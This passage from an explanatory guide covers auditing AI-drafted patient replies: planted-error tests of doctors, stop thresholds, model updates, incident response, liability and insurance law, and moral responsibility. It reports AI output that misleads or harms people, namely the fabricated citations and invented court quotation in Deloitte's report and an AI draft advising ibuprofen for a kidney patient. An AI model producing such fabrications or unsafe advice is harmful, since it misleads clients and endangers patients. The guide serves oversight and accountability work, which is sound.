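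### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The clinic can measure *q* directly by slipping drafts with known errors into the doctors' queue. Airport security similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

The best source of planted errors is the audit, which finds wrong drafts that got past a doctor. The clinic changes the names and details in these drafts and attaches them to invented patients with realistic records. The planted errors should include missing warnings and unasked questions as well as wrong doses. The clinic also plants some correct drafts to see how often doctors make them worse. The software must make it impossible to send any planted draft to a real patient, and someone should test that before the clinic plants any.

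Doctors should know that the clinic plants errors, but not when. If they catch 35 of 50 errors planted over a month, their catch rate is about 70%, with a likely range of 55% to 82%. That is precise enough to show whether reviewing has become much worse, or whether a change such as putting the last kidney test beside the draft has helped. The sample is too small to rank individual doctors, because one who catches seven of her ten planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%.

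A clinic should be slow to discipline doctors for missing a planted error, because doctors who expect punishment will put their effort into spotting the fakes and may learn to recognise the invented patients.

### Approval rates and seconds per review

Planted errors cost time, so managers may prefer figures that the software collects anyway, such as the share of drafts that doctors approve unchanged. Suppose doctors change only the wrong drafts they notice. Then

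approval rate = 1 − (share of drafts that are wrong × share of wrong drafts that doctors correct)

Three very different clinics can have the same approval rate:

| | Drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts corrected | Approved unchanged | Wrong drafts approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 1% | 100% | 99% | 0 |
| Clinic B | 5% | 20% | 99% | 40 |
| Clinic C | 10% | 10% | 99% | 90 |

Clinic A has an excellent system and careful doctors, while the doctors at Clinic C approve almost everything. Nobody could distinguish the two clinics by their approval rates. Planting 50 errors in the drafts would reveal the difference, because Clinic A's doctors would catch all of them and Clinic C's would catch about five.

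A change in the approval rate is more informative than a high rate. The example clinic's doctors approve 86% of escalated drafts. If that rises to 95% in a month with no change to the model or the rule, the doctors may be getting tired, and the clinic should plant more errors in the drafts. A low rate doesn't by itself show that the doctors are catching errors, because many edits are about style.

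Average review times can also mislead. Sharma and colleagues report that the eye surgeons' reviews averaged 28 seconds, with a standard deviation of 40 seconds. Because the standard deviation is larger than the average, many reviews must have been much shorter than 28 seconds and a few much longer.

The clinic should look at the share of approvals that took less time than reading requires, rather than at the average review time. A doctor needs about 15 seconds to read a 60-word draft, not counting the time to open the patient's record. If she approved a third of her medication drafts in less time than that, she can't have read those drafts properly. A long review time is little proof that she read carefully, since she may have been on the phone. If a manager ranks doctors by seconds per review, the doctors will just leave the window open for longer.

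### Which result stops the system

The clinic should decide this before the first audit, because once the results are in, somebody will usually have a good reason to wait another month.

If the auditors find a single reply that could have killed or seriously injured a patient, the system should stop answering that type of message the same day, even if the overall error rate looks fine.

The clinic also needs a rule for how many errors should make it stop sending drafts unread, and the rule has to allow for chance. The clinic accepted that about 2.3% of these drafts are wrong, so it should expect about seven errors in a sample of 300. If it stops at 14, it will stop when the error rate hasn't risen only about once in 80 audits, but it will catch a doubling of the rate only a little over half the time. If it stops at 12, it will catch a doubling about three times in four, but will have a false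 alarm about once in 20 audits. A sensible compromise is to investigate at 12 and stop at 14. Whatever threshold the clinic chooses, a sample of 300 won't reliably detect small changes.

If the clinic stops using the system for a type of message, it needs a workable alternative. It doesn't have the 17 doctors it would need to review every draft, so it may have to answer those messages by telephone for a while or tell patients that replies will take longer. The lead auditor should be able to stop the system without asking the practice manager. Restarting it should require a written explanation of what went wrong, signed by the person responsible for that type of message.

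### After a model update

An audit covers drafts written by a particular version of the model. When the supplier changes the model, the old results become much weaker evidence, so the clinic needs to test the new version on a set of past messages for which its doctors have already agreed what a good reply must contain.

Suppose it has 500 of these and runs both versions on them. Doctors who don't know which version wrote which draft find 25 wrong drafts from the old version and 20 from the new one. The new version fixed 17 of the old errors but made 12 new ones. The improvement could easily be chance. The 12 new errors deserve more attention than the total, because doctors who have learned where the old version tends to go wrong may not look for errors anywhere else.

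The confidence scores also need checking. If a score of 0.9 used to mean a 2% chance of error and now means 5%, the clinic's unchanged threshold lets through far more wrong drafts.

After that test, the new version can start with a small share of real messages while the old one handles the rest. Doctors need four extra hours a day to review 30 of its drafts before release, so a sample of 300 takes ten days. The clinic's contract must require the supplier to keep the old version available for that long and to announce changes in advance. According to TechTarget, Mello's warning about scope creep in Utah also covers such changes, because they may get less scrutiny than the original system did.

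Large accounting firms already re-test software when it changes, but the FRC found that they generally relied on the person in charge of a tool to notice when a change required re-testing. Two of the six firms made these people confirm once a year whether anything significant had changed. One required re-approval of every tool at least every three years. Annual or three-yearly checks may be enough for a stable program that analyses ledgers, but they would be far too infrequent for a language model that the supplier updates several times a year.

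### Hospitals, accountants and law firms

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Under this guidance, hospitals should name who monitors each AI tool, and check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than those that help with paperwork. Before buying a tool, they should ask how the supplier tested it and whether the supplier will test it on a sample that resembles their own patients. Afterwards, they should have a channel for hearing about updates that might call for an unplanned check.

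This advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify a sample size or an error rate at which to stop, and it doesn't say to include cases that no clinician saw. A hospital could follow all of it and still never measure its missed escalations. The guidance is also voluntary, as is the certification the Joint Commission plans to base on more detailed handbooks.

Its most useful proposal may be the confidential reporting of AI-related safety events to an independent body, with the hospital's and patients' identities hidden. A clinic might see a rare error once and treat it as a fluke, but reports from 50 clinics could reveal a pattern. Because reporting is voluntary, these reports can't show how common an error is.

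A more specialised scheme covers AI that writes to patients directly. PatientAI Collaborative's *Nation's Leading Health Systems and Industry Experts Launch AI Care Standard™* (2026) announces ten requirements and an audit tool made up of questions about how an organisation designs, governs and monitors the messages. The answers can show that a clinic has a monitoring policy, but someone still has to read the messages to find out whether they are right.

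The FRC found that most of the six largest accounting firms had well-established processes for approving software before use, though only two firms wrote a tool's limitations into the approval documents. The firms acknowledged that their approval processes might not cover the extra risks of AI, and were planning changes. They monitored tools much less closely once in use. They mostly counted how many teams used the popular tools, typically for licensing purposes, and none formally measured whether the tools made audits better.

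These findings come from information the firms supplied in 2024, when they used generative AI only for assistants such as chatbots, so practice may have improved. The web version of the review has a notice at the top warning that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF and that no person has verified the result.

In law, the duty to monitor mostly follows from the duty to supervise. According to Solicitors Journal, the SRA emphasises monitoring and evaluation in its compliance materials, alongside training and risk assessment. The court in *Ayinde* said that publishing guidance was not enough and more had to be done to ensure lawyers followed it. National Law Review recommends that organisations using AI agents regularly audit what the agents do and which internal data they can access.

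A law firm could pick 20 filings at random each month and have a lawyer from another team read every case they cite. If she finds nothing wrong in the first month, up to about 14% of all filings could still contain a bad citation, so the firm needs most of a year of clean results before it can claim that bad citations are rare. Software can check that every cited case exists, so she can spend her time judging whether each case supports the argument.

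### Internal or independent auditors

The clinic's own doctors know that its surgeons recommend waiting two weeks, not one, before a head bath. They can open patients' records without a new contract and start the audit this week. But they work with the people whose decisions they are judging, and they may know that the clinic has already announced how much time the system saves.

Outside auditors have less reason to be lenient, and can compare one clinic with another. They are also slower and more expensive. If they see only policies and summary figures, they will audit only the paperwork. They aren't automatically independent, because somebody chooses and pays them.

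Utah has been moving towards outside checks. In June 2026 the state's AI office told Reason that it was "exploring the role of third-party auditors" (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*). In October it announced a network of outside evaluators that includes CHAI and a research centre at Stanford. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026), they will assess a product's expected benefit, how it could fail and what evidence could change the decision to approve it. The state still decides whether a company may start.

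That is mainly a check on admission. Once a pilot is running, the company itself sends the state monthly data on performance, safety and adverse events, and the two meet monthly to discuss them, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*. Outside auditors are more necessary in the later phases. In August AI's new pilot, for example, prescribers will at first review refills before they are released, and later will review them only after release, as Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains. An evaluator who drew the sample from the raw records would be much harder to mislead than one who read the company's monthly report.

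A small clinic can get much of the benefit cheaply if its own doctors read the drafts and an outsider checks their work. The outsider draws the samples, so that nobody can leave out awkward cases, and rereads 30 of the 500 drafts. If the outsider agrees with all 30 decisions, they might still disagree with up to 10% of the rest, by the rule of three. This check is rough, but it would expose an internal team that approves nearly everything.

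### Do audits reduce harm?

An audit like this can show that an arrangement is failing, but there is very little evidence on whether auditing reduces harm to patients or clients. Nobody seems to have compared patients at clinics that audit AI drafts with patients at similar clinics that don't.

Even the effects of the AI tools themselves are poorly measured. A report from a summit held by the medical journal *JAMA*, quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026), found that the tools' health effects often go unquantified because evaluations are very difficult or not required. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that Brian Anderson, the head of CHAI, thinks the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

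The clinic's audit costs $20,000, with two readers for each of the 500 drafts at $20 a review. If a wrong reply does $2,000 of harm on average, the audit pays for itself if it prevents ten of them, about a third of the number that reach patients in a day. It seems likely to do so if the clinic uses the results to fix its list, its threshold or the doctors' screen. If the clinic changes nothing, it has spent $20,000 and 133 hours of doctors' time that could have gone into reviewing about 1,000 more drafts.

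A health system with 20 clinics could test the effect of auditing by starting it at ten randomly chosen clinics six months before the others. Outside doctors would then read samples of the replies that patients received from all 20, without knowing which clinics had started first.

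## When wrong advice has gone out

A clinic that audits its replies will eventually find a wrong one that a patient has already acted on. Suppose Dr Rao approved a draft telling a woman that she could take ibuprofen for her back. Nine days later, when the patient may still be taking the tablets, a nurse learns from a scanned hospital letter in the record that the patient has chronic kidney disease. The drafting system couldn't read scanned letters, and Dr Rao hadn't opened this one.

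### The first day

The clinic has six things to do, and different people can do several of them at once:

1. Protect the patient. A doctor telephones her, tells her to stop taking ibuprofen and arranges a kidney test that day. A written message isn't enough, because she may not read it until the evening.
2. Tell her what went wrong, including that an AI system wrote the advice and who approved it.
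3. Correct the record. The wrong reply stays there, marked as wrong, with the new advice beside it. Anyone who received a copy, such as her pharmacist, also gets the correction.
4. Keep the audit trail. Someone locks the stored record of the case and asks the supplier to keep its own logs.
5. Find other patients who may have received similar advice.
6. Report the error to the manager responsible for the system, the supplier, the insurer and any regulator whose rules require it.

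In England and Wales, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, though managers may worry that an honest explanation will invite a lawsuit. The doctor could say: "Last week we told you that you could take ibuprofen. That was wrong, because you have kidney disease. An AI system drafted the advice and Dr Rao approved it without seeing your hospital letter. I'm sorry. Please stop taking it now and come in this afternoon for a blood test."

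Finding the other patients takes longer. A search for "ibuprofen" would miss replies that mention a brand name or "anti-inflammatories". The error happened because the system can't read scanned letters, which could also have led to wrong advice about other drugs, such as diabetes tablets or blood thinners. The clinic should therefore search for every medication reply to a patient whose record contains a scanned letter.

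Suppose this search finds 480 replies. In 35 cases the letter mentions a condition that could make the advice dangerous, and a doctor calls those patients the same day. Another 90 letters are hard to interpret, so doctors read them within the week. The clinic can check a random sample of the other 355 replies. If it checks 60 and finds no errors, up to about 5% of the 355 could still be wrong, by the rule of three. The system shouldn't draft medication advice for patients with scanned letters until someone has fixed the cause.

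A lawyer who finds an invented case in a brief she has already filed should tell her client, the court and the other side before anyone else discovers it. Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability* recommends this kind of openness to limit the damage.

### Deloitte's refund

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte's final report, delivered in July 2025, cited academic papers that didn't exist and included a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025) reported in Fortune.

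An academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August. Correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that it asked Deloitte for an explanation by the end of the day.

In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained that its staff had used AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project, which were to complete and format the citations and to shorten a summary of a court case. Staff had reviewed the output but caught only some of the errors. Formatting citations looks like clerical work, so a reviewer might not expect it to change which sources a report relies on.

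The letter also claimed that Deloitte had told the client department what caused the errors. The department replied on 8 September that nobody had told it that AI was the cause, and asked Deloitte to correct the statement. It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11, because the report hadn't met professional standards and Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

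Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the report, and the firm sent corrected versions on 26 September. The covering letter lists an addition to the report about an AI tool that the department had agreed to for analysing computer code, but none about the AI use that produced the false citations.

Deloitte refunded the instalment, which was about 22% of the contract. On 14 October its chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with Deloitte's September letter, which described the output as reviewed in accordance with its training and policies.

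Here the firm answered for the report, and the department didn't have to prove negligence in court because it could point out that the last payment was for a report of professional quality. The refund was the size of that instalment, so it doesn't measure any harm the errors did. Deloitte maintains that its findings and recommendations were unaffected, and the department also said that the substance of the report stood. The review supporting this was independent of the project team, but not of Deloitte.

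### What an injured patient has to prove

A refund wouldn't help the woman who took ibuprofen if her kidneys failed. She would have to claim compensation, usually for negligence. In both the United States and Germany, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused her injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*).

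Duty is easy to establish, because Dr Rao approved advice for a patient of the clinic. Breach depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. If a careful doctor would have opened the hospital letter, Dr Rao can't defend herself by saying the AI system hadn't read it. If the letter had reached the clinic a day after she approved the reply, she might have given wrong advice without being negligent. In the US, a jury usually hears rival experts and then decides whether there was a breach, while a German court relies heavily on an expert it has appointed.

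Causation can be harder to prove than breach. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in 100 patients like her would have gone into hospital with kidney failure that month anyway, and that ibuprofen raises this to 15. For a patient who did go into hospital,

chance that the advice caused it = (15 − 10) / 15 = 33%

In England and most US courts, a claimant normally has to show that the breach more likely than not caused the injury, so she would lose on these figures alone. If ibuprofen had raised the number to 25, the chance that it caused her injury would be 60%, and she could win. Courts also look at the individual patient. Comparing a blood test from before she took the tablets with one from the day the clinic rang her might be much better evidence than any average, which is another reason to do the second test at once.

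Finally, she must have been harmed. If her kidneys are fine, there is probably little or nothing to compensate, even though Dr Rao's error was just as serious.

The patient can usually also sue the clinic. An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, so the patient wouldn't need to prove that the clinic itself did anything wrong. This may not apply if Dr Rao is self-employed. The clinic can also be negligent itself, for example if it gave Dr Rao 45 minutes to check 300 drafts or ignored an audit that had found the same fault. If no doctor read the reply, the claim would be about the decision to send it unread.

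*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) argues that the hospital should bear some of the blame if it designed the work so that doctors had too little time to check. Where the law makes several parties jointly liable, the patient may be able to collect the full compensation from one of them, who then has to recover the others' shares.

### Why suppliers are harder to sue

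The patient has never dealt with the company that made the drafting system. To sue it for negligence, she has to persuade a court that it owed her a duty and then show that it designed or tested the system carelessly. The evidence of carelessness is in the company's files. She may also be unable to reproduce the error, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

Even with that evidence, the supplier can argue that it sold a drafting tool, warned the clinic to check every draft, and relied on a doctor to do so. Because Dr Rao signed the draft, the supplier will say that she caused the harm, or at least most of it. This argument is weaker if no doctor read the reply, unless the supplier had told the clinic not to send replies unread.

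The law is also unsettled for more established medical software. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Aldhafeeri, 2025) reviewed 38 articles and found it unresolved who is liable when a radiologist relies on a tool cleared by the US regulator and the tool misses an abnormality.

| Whom the patient sues | What she has to prove | What is likely to be difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Dr Rao | A careful doctor would have opened the letter, and this would have prevented the injury | Causation |
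| The clinic, as employer | The same, and that Dr Rao was doing her job for the clinic | Causation |
| The clinic, for its own failings | A careful clinic would have organised the checking better, and this would have prevented the injury | Finding out what managers knew |
| The supplier, for negligence | The supplier owed her a duty and its carelessness caused the injury | Duty, evidence and the doctor's approval |
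| The supplier, under EU product liability law | The software was defective and the defect caused the injury | Showing that one wrong reply came from a defect |

### The EU's new product liability rules

The last row of the table comes from a 2024 European Union directive that makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. The directive treats software as a product, even when a company supplies it over the internet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that companies providing AI systems count as manufacturers.

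The new rules, in Directive (EU) 2024/2853, apply to any product that first reaches the market or enters service from 9 December 2026 onwards. The original text covered products marketed after 9 December, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Directiva (UE) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after 8 December. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, so the two sets of rules will operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

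A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A single wrong reply doesn't necessarily prove a defect. The patient's case would be stronger if she could show that the supplier sold a medication-advice system that ignored scanned letters without warning anyone.

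The directive makes that evidence easier to get. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant documents. In some cases the court can also presume part of her claim. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, give the example of a claimant who faces excessive technical difficulties despite disclosure. If she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court may presume it, and the supplier then has to disprove it.

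Suppliers also remain responsible after the sale for software they still control. If an update makes the system worse, they can't escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. In most countries, suppliers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence probably won't help much with hallucinations, which developers have known about for years, but it might cover a new kind of failure.

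The rules are much less useful to a solicitor's client than to a patient. Only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data for non-professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive doesn't cover lost money as such. Someone who loses a debt claim because of an AI-drafted brief will usually have to sue the solicitor for negligence or breach of contract.

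Services and "mere digital content" are also outside the directive, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Dr Rao's professional advice is a service, so the patient still needs to prove that Dr Rao was negligent. A supplier might argue that a wrong sentence about ibuprofen is only information. The patient would reply that she is complaining about the software that produced the sentence. Courts will have to decide who is right.

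A clinic can become liable as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on a supplier's system or substantially modifies it. A clinic that plans to rename a chatbot after itself should first ask a lawyer whether this would make it answerable for defects it did not create.

Patients normally have three years from learning of the harm to bring a claim. The outer limit is ten years, or 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. A clinic that deletes its audit trail after two years may have no evidence left to defend itself.

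### Which countries have enacted the directive

EU countries must write the directive into national law, and at least four had done so by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in August. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

In August another 11 countries had draft laws. Two of these, Slovakia and the Netherlands, were heading for adoption in the autumn, so the number of countries that have adopted laws may now be higher. Seven countries had only begun, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December. Ireland had published no draft, although the responsible ministry had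 indicated that it would meet the deadline.

These delays matter because an injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old national law, although courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. Finland and Sweden propose to let claimants use the presumptions without showing that their difficulties are "excessive". Germany lets courts order disclosure from people who aren't being sued, including suppliers and service providers. A German clinic might have to produce its audit trail in a patient's case against the software company, subject to confidentiality rules.

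None of this makes it easier to prove that a doctor or clinic was negligent. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) explored the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* In October, lawmakers disagreed about whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy now has its own decree, in force since 30 September, which gives people harmed by AI systems access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

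In the UK, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI systems as products. It expects to report late that year, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

### How people judge a doctor who overrules AI

Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI, so researchers have asked people to judge invented ones. Tacconelli and colleagues described a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consults the hospital's AI system about her chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the AI recommends a standard or non-standard dose, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient comes to harm in every version.

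Each participant read one of the four versions at random. They rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The final sample had 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 physicians from four German university hospitals, who answered in 2023 and 2024. The average ratings were:

| AI recommended | Doctor | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
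|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the physicians' third rating as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

All three groups thought accepting standard advice was more reasonable than rejecting it. When the advice was non-standard, they thought accepting and rejecting it were about equally reasonable. The evidence for this second finding is solid for US adults, for whom the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 points. It is weaker for the German physicians, because their results are compatible with a difference of almost 0.7 points, nearly as large as their gap for standard advice.

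An AI's support made a non-standard dose look more reasonable to US adults, even though the dose and the bad outcome were the same. They rated the treatment 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when the doctor had overruled the AI to give it.

In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors judged a radiologist accused of missing an abnormality on a scan. They sided with the patient more often when an AI system had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Telling them how often the AI raised false alarms tended to reduce this difference.

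We can't predict from either experiment how often doctors will lose in court. Participants read a short description without hearing witnesses, cross-examination or other jurors' arguments. Tacconelli and colleagues told them that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which the parties often dispute. Even the lowest average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so a less favourable rating isn't a verdict against the doctor. Participants also judged a chemotherapy dose, and might think differently about a routine letter that a doctor had 28 seconds to check.

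Still, the findings give Dr Rao a reason to be careful about overruling a draft that follows the usual guidelines. If she changes it and the patient comes to harm, the audit trail will show that she rejected the AI's standard advice. If she approves it, the trail will at least show that her advice matched the software's. A doctor concerned mainly about lawsuits may therefore approve standard advice even when she suspects it doesn't suit the patient. She can reduce the legal risk of departing from it by recording her reason, such as "kidney disease, so no ibuprofen".

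The findings give Dr Rao less reason to correct a draft that departs from standard care, because people judged accepting such advice about the same as rejecting it. But in both experiments, the patient had already been harmed. If she catches a dangerous draft, she may prevent the injury and therefore any lawsuit over it.

### How contracts and insurance move the cost

A court may hold the clinic liable, but the clinic's contracts and insurance largely determine whose money pays the patient.

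Suppose the clinic has to pay her $300,000 and a defect in the software was half to blame. In principle the clinic might recover $150,000 from the supplier. But if the contract limits the supplier's liability to the past year's fees of $50,000, the clinic and its insurer have to cover the other $250,000.

The contract can't take away the patient's rights against the supplier, because she never signed it. But the clinic may have agreed to *indemnify* the supplier, which means it could have to repay what the supplier pays out on her claim. Indemnities that AI companies offer their customers often cover copyright claims and not wrong advice, so an "indemnity" advertised in a sales brochure may not protect the clinic. In banking, JPMorgan also leaves losses from AI agents with the client, ActuIA reports.

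A supplier's terms may also restrict what the clinic can do with the system. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from using its models to give tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Having a doctor check each reply before release would almost certainly satisfy this. It is less clear whether Dr Ellis is "appropriately involved" in replies about minor ailments when she only approves the rule and reads a sample later. If she isn't, the clinic may be in breach of contract, and the supplier would have another argument for refusing to share the cost.

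Malpractice insurance can cover much of what remains. A policy may expressly cover advice from an AI system, as the Utah telehealth company's does, or expressly exclude it. Many disputes will probably be over policies that don't mention AI. If such a policy covers "professional services by a registered doctor", the insurer would struggle to refuse a claim about a reply that Dr Rao checked, but might well refuse one about a reply that no doctor saw. A doctor's personal policy may not protect the clinic, and an ordinary malpractice policy may not pay for a liability that the clinic took on only by contract, such as an indemnity to its supplier.

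The clinic can also lose its insurance cover if it reports the error late. Many malpractice policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force, and require the clinic to report a possible claim promptly. When the clinic finds the ibuprofen error, it should tell its insurer that day, even if the patient seems well.

Insurers are adjusting to the new product liability rules too. In Germany, AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns brokers that the new act could leave gaps in businesses' existing policies. Italy's decree allows a person harmed by an AI system to claim directly from the liability insurer.

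Before launch, the clinic should tell its insurer exactly how the arrangement will work: "An AI system will answer about 850 patient messages a day, and no doctor will read the replies before they go out. Does our policy cover harm from them?" If the insurer says no or won't answer in writing, the clinic needs different cover or has to go back to having a doctor check those replies before release.

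## Is the expert who signs still responsible?

Insurance can settle who pays for the ibuprofen error, but not whether Dr Rao deserves blame for it. She approved the reply and it carries her name. But she didn't write it, may have had only seconds to read it, and hadn't opened the scanned letter containing the fact that made it dangerous.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). That knowledge can include what the action was, what made it wrong, what might follow from it and, on some accounts, that she could have done something else.

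In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. His ignorance seems to excuse him, unless he had thrown away the staff booklet unread or ignored the sign above the button. Philosophers call either failure a *benighting act*, meaning an earlier act or omission that leaves someone unaware that what they do later is wrong.

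Dr Rao's responsibility depends largely on why she didn't know about the kidney disease. Suppose the clinic gave her eight minutes for the draft and put the hospital letter on her screen, and she skipped the letter to get home early. Then she had control, and her ignorance is her own fault. But if the clinic gave her 45 minutes for 300 drafts, she had nine seconds for each, which isn't long enough to read one. She could only approve the advice unchecked or hold up the queue.

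Even then she has only a partial excuse. If the drafts have a 5% error rate, she can work out that about 15 of the 300 are wrong and that she is signing most of them. Philosophers disagree about whether blame requires her to foresee the particular harm or only that somebody could get hurt. If a general expectation of harm is enough, she is partly to blame for carrying on, and so is the manager who set the 45 minutes, who had far more control over the timetable and could have done the same sum.

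Some philosophers set a stricter condition and blame people for their ignorance only if it results from something they knew was wrong when they did it. This would excuse a doctor who sincerely believed that nine seconds was enough. A profession would find this view hard to adopt, because the doctors who noticed least would be the least to blame. Most of the doctors in Biro's experiment still trusted the drafts after missing errors in them.

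### The case that the signature means little

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), asks who answers for a machine that learns. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from its manual what it will do, and this gives her control over it. We blame the user if a properly used candle burns the house down, and the manufacturer if the candle explodes. A lift that learns from the traffic in a building fits neither case. If it strands an executive for half an hour and he misses an important meeting, neither the building's staff nor the manufacturer could have predicted it. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control to be fairly blamed, and calls this a *responsibility gap*.

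In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias rejects expert sign-off as a way to close the gap, because the software is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. The clinic is between these two cases, with enough doctors to sign every medication reply but perhaps not enough to think about each one.

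Matthias's argument only partly fits a drafting system, since he was most concerned with machines that keep changing while people use them. If a language model stays the same between updates, the clinic can measure its error rate. Matthias objects that a statistic about overall performance doesn't tell us who is responsible for a particular error. He is right, but doctors prescribe drugs based on statistics and still answer for the choice. Dr Ellis can likewise answer for letting the system reply to people with colds, even though she couldn't have predicted any particular wrong sentence.

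Someone may also be held responsible for more than they deserve. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. A clogged pipe had also been causing trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with it.

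A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame, and this protects the technology. Elish accepts that the operators made serious mistakes, but other people had shaped those mistakes and attracted less attention. If a newspaper reported the ibuprofen case, "Doctor approved painkiller for kidney patient" would make a better headline than "Software could not read scanned letters".

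*Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to the law. A *liability sink* draws away legal claims as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" under competing interests.

In the usual arrangement, the AI makes a recommendation and the doctor either accepts it, and answers for reasoning she can't inspect, or replaces it with her own, and gains little from the AI. Injured patients will tend to claim against her because suppliers are harder to sue. Lawton and colleagues point out that even if her employer pays, the claim usually depends on finding her at fault. Suppliers have a reason to leave the final decision to her, since software that only "supports" a doctor's decision is cheaper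 and quicker to bring to market than software that makes a diagnosis.

Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns that doctors may face allegations of negligence if they reject good AI advice, and may become the obvious target if they follow bad advice. The law firm Marks & Clerk quotes this warning.

Doctors also suffer after an error, sometimes with depression or post-traumatic stress. Finding out what went wrong can help them recover, but that is difficult if nobody can explain why the AI wrote what it did. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin argue that AI assistance could add to doctors' legal risk and emotional strain (reported in Medical Economics, 2025). It isn't clear that this is happening. Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, found two Chinese studies with conflicting results. In one, of 6,726 radiologists, 40.9% of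 those who used AI had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who didn't. In the other, radiologists who had used AI for longer had less burnout.

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise faulty systems. Suppose a regulator refuses to approve the clinic's software because it would send 50 wrong replies a day, but agrees once the clinic promises that a doctor will check every draft. If the doctors catch 30% of the errors, 35 wrong replies will still go out each day, and the doctors will get the complaints. Even a weak check is worth having, but the regulator should ask how many errors the doctors catch before relying on their checks.

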